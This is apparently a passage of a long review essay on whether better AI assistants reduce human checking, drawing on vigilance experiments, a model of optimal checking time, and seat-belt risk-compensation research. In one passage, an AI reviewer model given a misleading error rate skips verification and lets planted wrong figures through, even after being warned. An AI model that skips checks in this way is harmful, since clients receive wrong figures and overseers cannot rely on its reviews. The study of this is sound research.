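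*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%), drawn from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift in criterion was about as large for professionals as for novices, and it grew with the gap between the two prevalences.

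Feedback after every picture increased the shift by about another standard deviation, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Summaries after each block of pictures made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from a single publication.

The evidence for the feedback result has weaknesses. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions to see what changed the size of the effects, and two were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Smaller studies also tended to find larger shifts in the criterion, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Even so, the researchers had predicted that feedback would enlarge the shift, and separate experiments support that prediction. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification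 of blast cells* (2025), for example, tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, rarity made both groups stricter when they got feedback but had no significant effect on either when they didn't.

Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments that give constant feedback may exaggerate how much people miss at work, where feedback is scarce. Work with an AI assistant resembles both settings. Nobody tells the clerk about a wrong payment that slipped through, so in that respect feedback is missing. But a clerk who opens an invoice and finds that the payment matches gets a kind of feedback, and with a 99% reliable assistant the payment nearly always matches. Careful checkers get the most feedback of this kind. No search experiment shows whether it has the same effect as a message on a screen.

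### Telling people that they miss a lot

If accurate feedback can make people too strict, inaccurate feedback might correct them. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues told people they had missed a target in 20% of the cases where they had correctly said there was none. People then caught more of the real targets and raised more false alarms.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tried something similar with 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. The 60 participants had no medical training, so the researchers chose cancers that were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. After each block, two groups read invented figures about their performance. One group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that its own members were missing about 40%. The other read that its members were missing about 16.5%,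 and a control group read nothing.

People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the control group, but they took longer to declare a mammogram clear and raised more false alarms. They had not become better at telling cancers from clear mammograms, so they were trading misses for false alarms. Yet they reported the least effort and motivation of the three groups, which is another reason to judge vigilance by what people do rather than what they report. People who believed they were doing well performed no differently from the control group, so mild praise, at least, did not make them careless.

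In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues tried to reduce both misses and false alarms by telling people that they were making too many of each. Misses did not reliably fall, and false alarms rose. A passage explaining why missed cancers matter and urging people to search as well as they could worked better. Its readers missed fewer cancers than readers of a neutral passage, with no detectable increase in false alarms. People can evidently search more carefully for rare things when they have a reason to, even when those things don't become more common.

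### Does alertness carry over?

The evidence so far is about people missing more of a target when it becomes rare. With AI assistants, severe errors may be just as common as before, while the minor ones have gone. The argument therefore also depends on whether losing the minor errors makes people miss more of the severe ones.

Wolfe and his colleagues came close to testing this in 2007, when they tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. One was to add common targets to the search in the hope that people would find more of the rare ones. Peltier and Becker report that this didn't work. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts of pictures with common targets and feedback, but this also raised false alarms.

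Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built on that success in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They tried a new method, scattering extra displays with known targets through the task and telling people afterwards where the target had been. In their first experiment, which had a single target, 50 students got these "probes" and 52 got a burst for comparison. Both methods raised the catch rate on the ordinary displays by a similar amount, without raising false alarms.

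Their second experiment is the most useful for judging the claim. In it, 160 people looked for two targets at once, a T hidden among Ls and an O hidden among Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. For some participants, every probe contained the same letter, and for others the probes were split 80/20 or 50/50 between the two letters.

The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more its catch rate improved. The probes also made people more careful in one sense, since they searched for about 150 milliseconds longer before giving up on a display, but the catch rate for a letter that never appeared in the probes did not improve.

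A third experiment used an eye tracker to record where people looked. When most probes contained an O, people's first dozen or so glances at a display went disproportionately to the Qs, which resemble an O. This made them more likely to reach an O before giving up. In a fourth experiment, half of the participants got no feedback on the probes. The catch rate for the frequently probed letter rose with or without feedback, so Becker and colleagues concluded that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. Feedback did seem to help a little with the letter that appeared in only 20% of the probes.

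If minor errors work like probes, they keep people ready for more minor errors of the same sort. A clerk who keeps finding misspelt names will get good at finding misspelt names. An assistant's small mistakes would then do little to protect its users from serious ones, but this also weakens the case that a better assistant is dangerous. If the misspelt names never helped the clerk spot forged invoices, removing them won't make the clerk worse at it.

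How far this goes depends on what counts as the same sort of error. Becker and colleagues deliberately used two letters with no features in common, and they leave open whether varied probes from one category, such as weapons, would help people find other members of it. The 2007 bursts helped people who were looking for guns and knives, even though the examples in the bursts differed from those in the rest of the task. Encountering one wrong figure might well prepare someone for another, but it is harder to see how it would prepare them for a missing paragraph.

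### After a failure

People form opinions of machines, which they don't do with a set of pictures. Someone who catches an assistant making a mistake may trust it less in general, and this could make them more alert to other kinds of errors, even if practice at searching for one kind does not.

Automation researchers call one sign of this the first-failure effect, in which people tend to cope worst with the first failure of a machine that has always worked and better with later ones. The air traffic experiment by Thackray and Touchstone fits this pattern, since people with the automated aid were slow to respond only to its first failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) examined two kinds of first failure, one where a decision aid gives wrong advice and one where it gives none. The distinction matters here because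 a user who has learned to look for wrong statements may not have learned to look for missing ones.

A fault can reduce people's trust in an automated system even after its performance recovers. In a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, controlling the pumps by hand or leaving them to automatic controllers. When a fault occurred, trust fell and took several more runs to recover, even though production recovered quickly. Lee and Moray described this with an equation in which trust depends on the plant's performance, whether there is a fault, and how much people trusted the plant before. Because earlier trust carries forward, the effect of a fault fades gradually.

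A more accurate assistant could leave users less wary when an error comes, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose each correct output repairs a fifth of the remaining damage that an error did to the user's trust. About 11% of the damage remains after 10 correct outputs, and practically none after 100. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, the user therefore tends to be still a little wary when the next error comes, but if it is wrong one time in a hundred, the user has usually returned to full trust long before then. This is probably the best argument that small errors keep people alert.

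But the evidence for each step is shaky. When researchers repeated a closely related pasteurisation experiment by Muir and Moray, operators relied more on automatic control than on manual control, whereas the original operators had relied more on manual. In Lee and Moray's own account, people's choice of control also depends on their confidence in doing the job by hand. An operator who distrusts the automatic pumps but is worse at running them by hand will leave them on automatic. The experiments with gauges showed that trust is at best loosely related to how closely people monitor a machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency in experts or novices.

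### Severe errors that people never meet

An assistant's minor errors could also mislead people about how much harm it can do. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Some participants read the odds, while others estimated them by drawing as many sample outcomes as they liked. In one problem, they chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Nearly two thirds of those who read the odds took the certain loss, compared with just over a quarter of those who sampled.

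Most of the samplers had drawn only about fifteen times in all. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster has a 48% chance of never seeing it. People also gave more weight to what they had seen most recently, which usually wasn't the rare event. So they acted as if the rare loss were less likely than it was. People who read about rare events, by contrast, tend to give them too much weight.

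Severe AI errors may occur in far fewer than one in ten outputs. If one output in 1,000 contains such an error, a person who has used the assistant 200 times has an 82% chance of never having received one. That person might have corrected twenty minor errors and have a fair idea of how often the assistant is wrong, but correcting minor errors, however many, would not show them how badly wrong it can be.

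Small errors might even make people less ready for serious ones. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley had people judge the manager of a space mission whose questionable decision had ended in success, failure, or a success due to luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed. In another exercise, people decided whether to drive a rover on Mars when a storm might damage it. Those who had heard about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk, and seem to have taken those near misses as a sign that the rover could cope.

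A user who has fixed dozens of an assistant's mistakes in a few seconds each could similarly conclude that its mistakes do little harm. Such mistakes are only loosely comparable to near misses, because a misspelt name was never going to cause a disaster. The comparison is closer when the same fault can cause both small and serious errors. An assistant that invents a harmless date in a memo could also invent a dose in a prescription, and someone who shrugs off the date has taken a warning as reassurance. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in 2012 that near misses can make people more cautious when it is obvious how close things came to going wrong, but users seldom get that information from an assistant's small errors.

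### From searching pictures to reading an AI's work

None of the experiments in this section involved people reading an AI assistant's output, so applying their results to assistants is inference. Some of the differences make the results of the search experiments look too pessimistic. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A draft contract also stays in view, so the reader can go back over a clause that looked odd.

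Other differences point the other way. A person looking for a T knows exactly what it looks like, but an error in a legal summary can be a wrong date, a misread judgment or an omitted case. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of pictures, and few went below 1%. Severe errors by a good assistant may be much rarer than that, in which case the smartphone game is the nearest comparison.

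The most important difference is that participants in search experiments have to look at every picture, even if they look badly or stop early, whereas a clerk can approve an invoice without opening it. Small errors may help mainly by keeping clerks in the habit of opening invoices. A clerk who opens one only to check the spelling of a name could also notice a payment with three extra zeros, but would probably still miss a forged invoice. The probe experiments didn't test this habit, because their participants had to look.

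## When is it sensible to check a better assistant less?

A clerk checking a batch of payments can decide how long to spend on each one, and may be right to spend less time when the assistant improves. Under Moray and Inagaki's (2000) standard, the clerk is complacent only if an ideal observer would check more.

This standard is useful only if someone can work out what the ideal observer would do. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to do this for a multi-task flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, and found that the same division had the lowest penalty however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation fell short of this ideal, though they came closer to it over time.

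A person checking an AI assistant's drafts has a simpler problem, because they can take one draft at a time and only have to decide when to stop. Lijo has worked out the best time to stop, which in that model depends heavily on how reliable the assistant is.

### How long to spend on a draft

The model builds on a theory of search that Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. A worker receives a draft and checks it for *V* minutes. Four other quantities matter:

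- *q* is the error rate, here the chance that the draft contains an error.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error if there is one.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error that the worker finds.
- *c* is the time it takes somebody to deal with an error that escapes.

Lijo assumes that a worker who hasn't yet found the error is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any other. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, a worker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each extra minute adds less than the one before.

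The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is the checking time plus the cost of any error:

*V* + *q* × [(1 − e^(−*V*/κ)) × *R* + e^(−*V*/κ) × *c*]

The worker should keep checking for as long as another minute saves more than a minute. It can save something only if the draft still contains an error that the worker hasn't found, and the probability of that is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ). The worker then has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding the error in the next minute, and finding it saves *c* − *R*. So the time to stop is when

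*q* × e^(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*) ÷ κ = 1.

Solving this for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

If the error rate is below *q*†, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves, and the worker should use the draft unchecked. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error takes 600 minutes (ten hours) to undo, so *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

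### Why escaped errors stay level

The quantity *q* × e^(−*V*/κ) is also the rate of escaped errors per output, because it multiplies the error rate by the share of errors missed. The worker always stops checking when this rate has fallen to the same level, *q*†, which takes longer with a worse assistant.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Expected cost per draft |
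|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 | 3.0 minutes |

The worker's catch rate falls from 92% to 15%, but they are making the best possible use of their time. No more errors get through than before, and the total cost of each draft falls to a third of what it was. An experimenter who measured only the catch rate might well report severe complacency. In this model, a better assistant makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so good that checking it is no longer worthwhile.

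As long as checking is still worthwhile, anything that makes errors quicker to find reduces the number that escape. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, *q*† would halve, and so would the number of escaped errors. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a related argument that in regulated firms, the cost of checking may limit AI use more than the frequency of errors does. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

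### Trusting the assistant too much

So far the worker has known the true error rate. Suppose instead that the assistant is wrong in 10% of drafts but the worker thinks it is wrong in 1%. The worker then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 85 errors escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. The shorter checks save about 12 minutes a draft, but dealing with the extra errors takes longer than that, leaving a net loss of 33.5 minutes a draft.

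A worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* lets through *m* times as many errors and loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes a draft, provided they still check a little. The same formula applies to overestimates. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes a draft, so it is much better to overestimate than to underestimate.

Over-trust does the most harm when the assistant is mediocre. If the true error rate is 1% and the worker thinks it is 0.1%, the worker skips a check that was barely worth doing and loses only about four seconds per draft.

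Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which people use the time they save to take on more projects. If people judge the AI accurately, a more capable AI improves their joint results. If they overrate it, they can cut their own effort so much that a more capable AI makes the results worse, at least over part of the range of AI capability. People who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

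A worker therefore needs good evidence before leaving an assistant unchecked. If thorough audits of *k* drafts find no errors, the worker can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*k*. Showing that the rate is below *q*† takes roughly 3/*q*† error-free drafts, each thoroughly audited, or 352 in Lijo's example. The audits have to cover the kind of task in question and be good enough to find any error, so drafts that the worker skimmed and approved don't count.

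People who already check less collect little of this evidence. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never learn whether a machine is better than they are, partly because they choose which of its decisions to verify.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was reviewing other AI systems' work. Each draft gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole draft. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and was worth doing if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error.

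When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, as predicted. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either everything in the draft or nothing, and it switched from one to the other close to the break-even point.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, when 30% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, though it had always looked something up when given the true figure. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases, up from none. Under the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer failed to correct an error only when it had not looked up a line that would have exposed it. Warning the reviewer that the 3% figure was unverified did not solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted the warning and still checked nothing.

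The experiment also shows the value of an audit. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had written 140 briefs with no planted errors, and all of them were correct. That puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. A reviewer with no information about Haiku's record checked every line of 20 of these briefs and found nothing to correct.

None of this is evidence about people. Lijo tested a single model and gave it the costs in its instructions, so the results mostly show that it could do the calculation. They also don't show how well it finds rare errors, because only one draft at the 5% error rate contained an error and none at 2% did. The results do matter for AI systems that review other AI systems' work, since a misleading track record could lead them to stop reviewing it.

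### When some errors cost far more than others

In Lijo's model, every error takes the same time to put right. The calculation below, which is not Lijo's, keeps the other numbers from the example but adds a severe error that takes 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, to put right. When the assistant improves, the total error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the rate of severe errors stays at one draft in 1,000. Severe errors take as long to find as minor ones.

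One user prices every error at 600 minutes. The other knows what a severe error costs and weighs the two kinds separately, which changes the best checking time to

*V* = κ ln{[*q*(minor) × (*c*(minor) − *R*) + *q*(severe) × (*c*(severe) − *R*)] ÷ κ}.

| | Prices all errors alike, 10% error rate | Prices all errors alike, 1% error rate | Prices severe errors correctly, 10% error rate | Prices severe errors correctly, 1% error rate |
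|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time per draft | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Share of errors missed | 8.5% | 84.7% | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| All escaped errors per 100,000 drafts | 847 | 847 | 422 | 77 |
| Escaped severe errors per 100,000 drafts | 8.5 | 85 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Expected cost per draft, all included | 23.4 minutes | 56.3 minutes | 21.8 minutes | 17.9 minutes |

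A user who treats all errors as equally serious does much worse with the better assistant. Ten times as many severe errors get through, and the average loss per draft more than doubles. This user is diligent and attentive, and knows exactly how often the assistant is wrong. Their only mistake is to underestimate the harm from the one error in a hundred that is severe. With the old assistant, that mistake added less than two minutes to the average loss per draft.

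Severe escapes rise tenfold because the share of errors that are severe rises from 1% to 10%. As long as this user checks at all, total escapes stay at *q*†, so severe escapes depend only on that share. If severe errors had become ten times rarer along with the minor ones, the same number would have escaped as before.

A user who weighs severe errors correctly checks only slightly less. They miss over 80% fewer errors in total, but even they miss nearly twice as many severe ones as before. With the old assistant, minor errors were part of the reason to check, and users found severe ones along the way. Without the minor errors, the last few minutes of checking are no longer worth the time. A rise in missed severe errors therefore doesn't by itself show that users have become complacent. However many minor errors disappear, the number of severe errors missed can't rise above 8.3 per 100,000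 drafts.

Severe errors also make it much harder to justify not checking. If they were the only errors left, checking would be worthwhile until they occurred in fewer than about one draft in 12,000. Showing that they were that rare would take about 36,000 audits that found no errors, which would take a clerk handling 1,000 payments a month three years.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, found a comparable problem in a model of how much effort people put into a task when an AI's help sometimes fails. If the AI becomes more helpful when it works but fails just as often, people sensibly put in less effort, and have less of their own work to fall back on when it fails. Average output can then drop, depending on how quickly the returns to extra effort diminish.

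### Who pays for an escaped error

In Lijo's model, *c* is the total time everyone loses to an escaped error, although the worker who does the checking may lose very little of it. Suppose the total is 600 minutes, but the worker loses only 60 of them and a client loses the rest. For the worker, *q*† is now 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. A worker who considered only their own time would have no reason to check an assistant that was wrong in one draft out of ten.

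Employers can try to close this gap by paying for accuracy, but that gets more expensive as the assistant improves. If workers earn a bonus for each correct output, careful checking earns them extra only when the assistant has made an error. When errors become ten times rarer, the same care earns a tenth as much, so the bonus has to be ten times larger. Bastani and Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes their research. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that under any scheme that rewards accuracy alone, however elaborate, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as errors become rarer, though it may grow much more slowly than a simple bonus would. Their theorem assumes that people care only about pay and effort, but many professionals also check their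 work because they would be ashamed not to. It also doesn't cover schemes that take account of how much harm an error did.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the option of doing the job by hand to those of using the AI with or without checking it. Because the worker hands over either the whole job or none of it, a small change in the AI or in the worker's ability can cause a sudden switch between these options.

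A better AI can do harm in a case built from the values in their example. A worker gets a job right 75% of the time by hand, the AI gets it right 65% of the time, and the worker can't spot the AI's errors at all. If the job is fairly quick, the worker does it by hand. When the AI improves to 70%, the effort it saves outweighs the worker's losses from the extra failures, so they hand everything over and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The employer, who loses more from each failure, is worse off until the AI gets about 74% of jobs right.

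In this example, a better AI leads to more failures even though the worker judges it accurately. This doesn't happen with Lijo's worker, because that worker already uses the assistant and counts every cost, including costs to others. Huang and colleagues also find that being too optimistic about the AI makes the problem worse.

Huang and colleagues use records of clinicians reading X-rays, only to illustrate how their model could be applied to real data. One clinician got 44.7% of cases entirely right alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, in about a third less time. From this, the researchers infer that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But there were 38 cases, so the clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with the AI, and the estimated catch rate is based on a single case.

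The reader of a report can often ignore it instead of checking or trusting it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows that checking is then the best choice only in a middle range of reliability. If a check takes one hour, a correct result is worth five hours, and acting on a wrong one loses twenty, it makes sense to ignore sources that are right less than 20% of the time, trust those that are right more than 95% of the time, and check those in between. If checking takes too long, it is never the best choice.

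### Which assumptions carry the result

Lijo proves that over-trust leads to less checking and more escapes, whatever the relationship between checking time and the chance of finding an error. The finding that total escapes stay level is less robust.

The answer depends partly on how people search for errors. If the worker stops checking after finding one error, missed errors come to 0.60% of drafts when the assistant is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time. Even an ideal worker would then miss slightly more errors with the better assistant.

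The model also assumes that even a 50-second check has some benefit. Real checks often need some set-up time, for example to find the right invoice. If five minutes of set-up is added to Lijo's example (again, this calculation is not Lijo's), checking is still worthwhile at a 10% error rate, and 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. With a better assistant that makes errors in 2% of drafts, checking is no longer worthwhile, so all 2% go out with an error. That is more than double the earlier share, though the worker has done nothing wrong. The average cost of a draft still falls by about half.

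The model also assumes that rare errors take the same time to find as common ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that they take longer, because people miss a larger share of rare targets (the low-prevalence effect), so a more accurate system can take more effort to verify. If κ doubled to 10 minutes as the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, checking would stop being worthwhile and escapes would rise from 0.85% to 1%. κ could also grow because people lose the skill to recognise errors, which *The Institutional Window* (2026) models. However, the low-prevalence effect arises partly because people give up sooner. The model already includes this as a shorter *V*, so counting it again in κ would exaggerate the problem.

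Finally, a worker in the model finds any error if they look long enough, which isn't true of someone who runs the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that had no visible symptoms. They had run generic checks instead of tests designed to expose possible defects, and more of the same checks would hardly have helped.

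The assumption that users know how much harm errors cause is the most damaging of these when it is false. In the two-error example, users who misjudged that harm ended up worse off with the better assistant, and users seldom encounter the severe errors that would correct their estimate.

There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when it was easier to verify or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. They adjusted in the right direction, but the experiment doesn't show whether they adjusted by the right amount.

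It is hard to tell from people's behaviour alone whether they were sensible to check less. In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that Lijo reanalyses, consultants worked on a task that looked ordinary but that the AI model GPT-4 handled badly. Those without AI took 38 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes, and 70.6% got it right. The GPT-4 users may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly and decided that avoiding a wrong answer in an experiment wasn't worth another seven minutes. Lijo suggests that researchers would have to vary the stakes or tell people how often the AI is wrong to distinguish these explanations.

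## Did seat belts and helmets make people take more risks?

A better assistant makes errors rarer and a seat belt makes crashes less deadly, but either might lead people to take less care. Researchers have debated this response, called risk compensation, for half a century in road safety, where they can count deaths.

Much of the argument is about how much of the safety benefit is lost when people change their behaviour. In a book on traffic safety published online by Science Serving Society, Leonard Evans distinguishes the reduction in harm that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour from the actual reduction. If engineers expect 10% fewer deaths but changes in behaviour reduce that to 7%, 30% of the benefit has been offset. People are still safer than before because the offset is only partial. A full offset would leave the number of deaths unchanged.

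### Peltzman and Wilde

The economist Sam Peltzman proposed in 1975 that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and raises the chance of death or injury. He argued that safety equipment reduces that chance, so drivers choose to drive more intensely, which also endangers pedestrians.

*Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* (Streff, 1986) describes how Peltzman tested this. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to US road death rates from 1947 to 1965, using income, alcohol consumption, driving speeds and other factors, and used it to predict the rates for 1966 to 1972. The US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features in new cars in the mid-1960s. If these saved lives, death rates should have fallen below the prediction, but they didn't. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), Peltzman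 recalls that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". Peltzman concluded that the rules had caused more accidents, and that extra deaths outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

Peltzman found a full offset, but his theory doesn't require one. A driver who gives up a tenth of the extra safety to drive faster fits the theory as well as one who gives up all of it.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in 1982, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk, and drive faster or slower until the risk they feel matches it. The target depends on the perceived advantages and disadvantages of risky and cautious behaviour, such as the time saved by speeding and the chance of a fine. A seat belt doesn't directly change any of these, so under his theory it should not make people safer in the long run. Wilde meant the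 theory to apply to road users as a community over a long period, not to every individual.

The table shows what different amounts of compensation would do if everyone started wearing a belt that halved their chance of dying in a crash. It assumes that crashes involving pedestrians rise in the same proportion as all others.

| Change in driving | Deaths of car occupants | Deaths of pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
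| None | Fall by 50% | No change |
| 20% more crashes (partial offset) | Fall by 40% | Rise by 20% |
| Twice as many crashes (full offset for occupants) | No change | Double |

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, but riskier driving endangers them, so pedestrian deaths are a good test of whether belts change how people drive. Crashes would have to increase enormously for riskier driving to cancel out the protection belts give occupants, and such an increase should be easy to see.

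### How belted people drive

The most direct test is to watch people drive before and after they start wearing belts. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory, the share of drivers who wore them rose from 16% to 77%. *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (Lund and Zador, 1984) compared driving there with driving in Nova Scotia, where neither the law nor belt use had changed. Relative to Nova Scotians, Newfoundlanders drove about as they had before, except that they drove more slowly on expressways, which is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

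*Mandatory belt use and driver risk taking* (O'Neill, Lund and Zador, 1985) also found no increase in speed, close following, or risk-taking at turns and yellow lights. In a longer study, drivers took sharp curves more slowly eight or nine months after a belt law took effect than they had twelve months earlier, before the law.

The Newfoundland comparison is strong evidence against a large, immediate effect, because about three in five drivers had started wearing seat belts and the study had a control group. It is weaker evidence against a small or slow effect. Roadside observers also can't measure whether drivers are paying less attention.

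A Dutch study followed individuals for longer. Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, investigated why deaths in the Netherlands had fallen less than expected after a belt law. People who did not normally wear a belt drove an instrumented car along a motorway, once with a belt and once without. They also changed lanes sharply and braked in front of an obstacle. These drivers and a comparison group of regular wearers returned a year later for another motorway test. According to Reinhardt-Rutland (2001), in *Seat-belts and behavioural adaptation*, Janssen found that people who switched to wearing belts drove slightly faster and followed other cars more closely over the year. This looks like a partial offset of the belts' safety benefit, and Newfoundland's observers could easily have missed a change that gradual.

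Streff tried to isolate the effect of the belt by having students drive a go-kart around a clay track. Each student drove two sets of 15 laps, and half the students put on or took off a safety harness between the sets. Students with the harness drove no faster than students without it. But those who put it on halfway through sped up more than those who took it off or made no change. Streff suggested that people feel the extra safety only when they can compare it with going without. If so, a new belt wearer might drive faster for a while, but someone who has always worn one would have nothing to compare it with.

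Reinhardt-Rutland, by contrast, expected the effect to grow over time. Braking hard without a belt throws the driver towards the windscreen and dashboard, which is frightening, and Reinhardt-Rutland argues that these small frights teach people to drive carefully. Drivers who wear belts no longer get them. Lessons learned through fear fade slowly, so the full effect might take years to appear, and people who learn to drive with a belt would never get the lessons. The idea that small errors keep a clerk alert follows the same reasoning.

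### What happened to the death rate?

Researchers soon disputed Peltzman's statistics. Joksch argued that the factors in the model were too closely correlated to separate their effects reliably. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some offset, but the benefits of the equipment appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of an offset.

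Studies using broadly similar methods had therefore found a full offset, a small one and almost none. National death rates also depend on such things as the economy, the price of fuel and the age of drivers, so any estimate depends on how well the model predicts what would have happened without the regulations. Peltzman's result also doesn't isolate the effect of wearing belts, because the regulations covered many devices and drivers could leave their belts undone. Even in the 1980s, on average only about 30% of people in the front seats wore belts in states that did not require it.

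State belt laws provided a better test. New York's took effect in December 1984, and nearly every other state followed over the next decade, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Evans and Graham made this comparison in 1991 and found that the laws saved the lives of car occupants. They also found weak evidence of more deaths among some people outside cars, though far too few to cancel the benefit. Their data ended in 1987, when most of the laws were a year or two old.

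Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had data up to 1997 and belt-use rates for each state. Earlier studies that used such rates had a problem because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Places with more belt use can therefore have more deaths even if belts save lives.

Cohen and Einav showed how much this matters by analysing their data in three ways. The table gives the estimated change in deaths per mile driven for each 1% rise in belt use.

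| Method | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states with each other | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Follow each state over time | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Follow each state, using only changes in belt use due to laws | −0.13% | −0.04% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The first row shows more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists where more people wear belts, as Peltzman's theory predicts. But it also shows more deaths among the people wearing the belts, which belts are very unlikely to have caused, since they prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. The simplest explanation is that both numbers reflect dangerous roads. Both turn negative once each state is compared with its own past.

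The third method deals with the possibility that people buckle up because their state's roads have become more dangerous. It uses only the part of the rise in belt use that came from a new law. This works if the timing of the law was unrelated to trends in road deaths. That assumption seems reasonable, since a government survey found that timing depended mostly on legislative agendas, and Cohen and Einav found no sign that rising deaths led states to pass laws sooner.

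Garbacz's results depended on his method. His 1985 paper found little or no offset. According to Cohen and Einav, his later studies used data on belt use without accounting for why people buckled up, and seemed to support Peltzman.

One of their results doesn't fit. In one version of their analysis, states that let police stop drivers just for being unbelted had about 9% more deaths among people outside cars. The increase disappeared when they used the death rate itself instead of its logarithm, and they didn't explain it.

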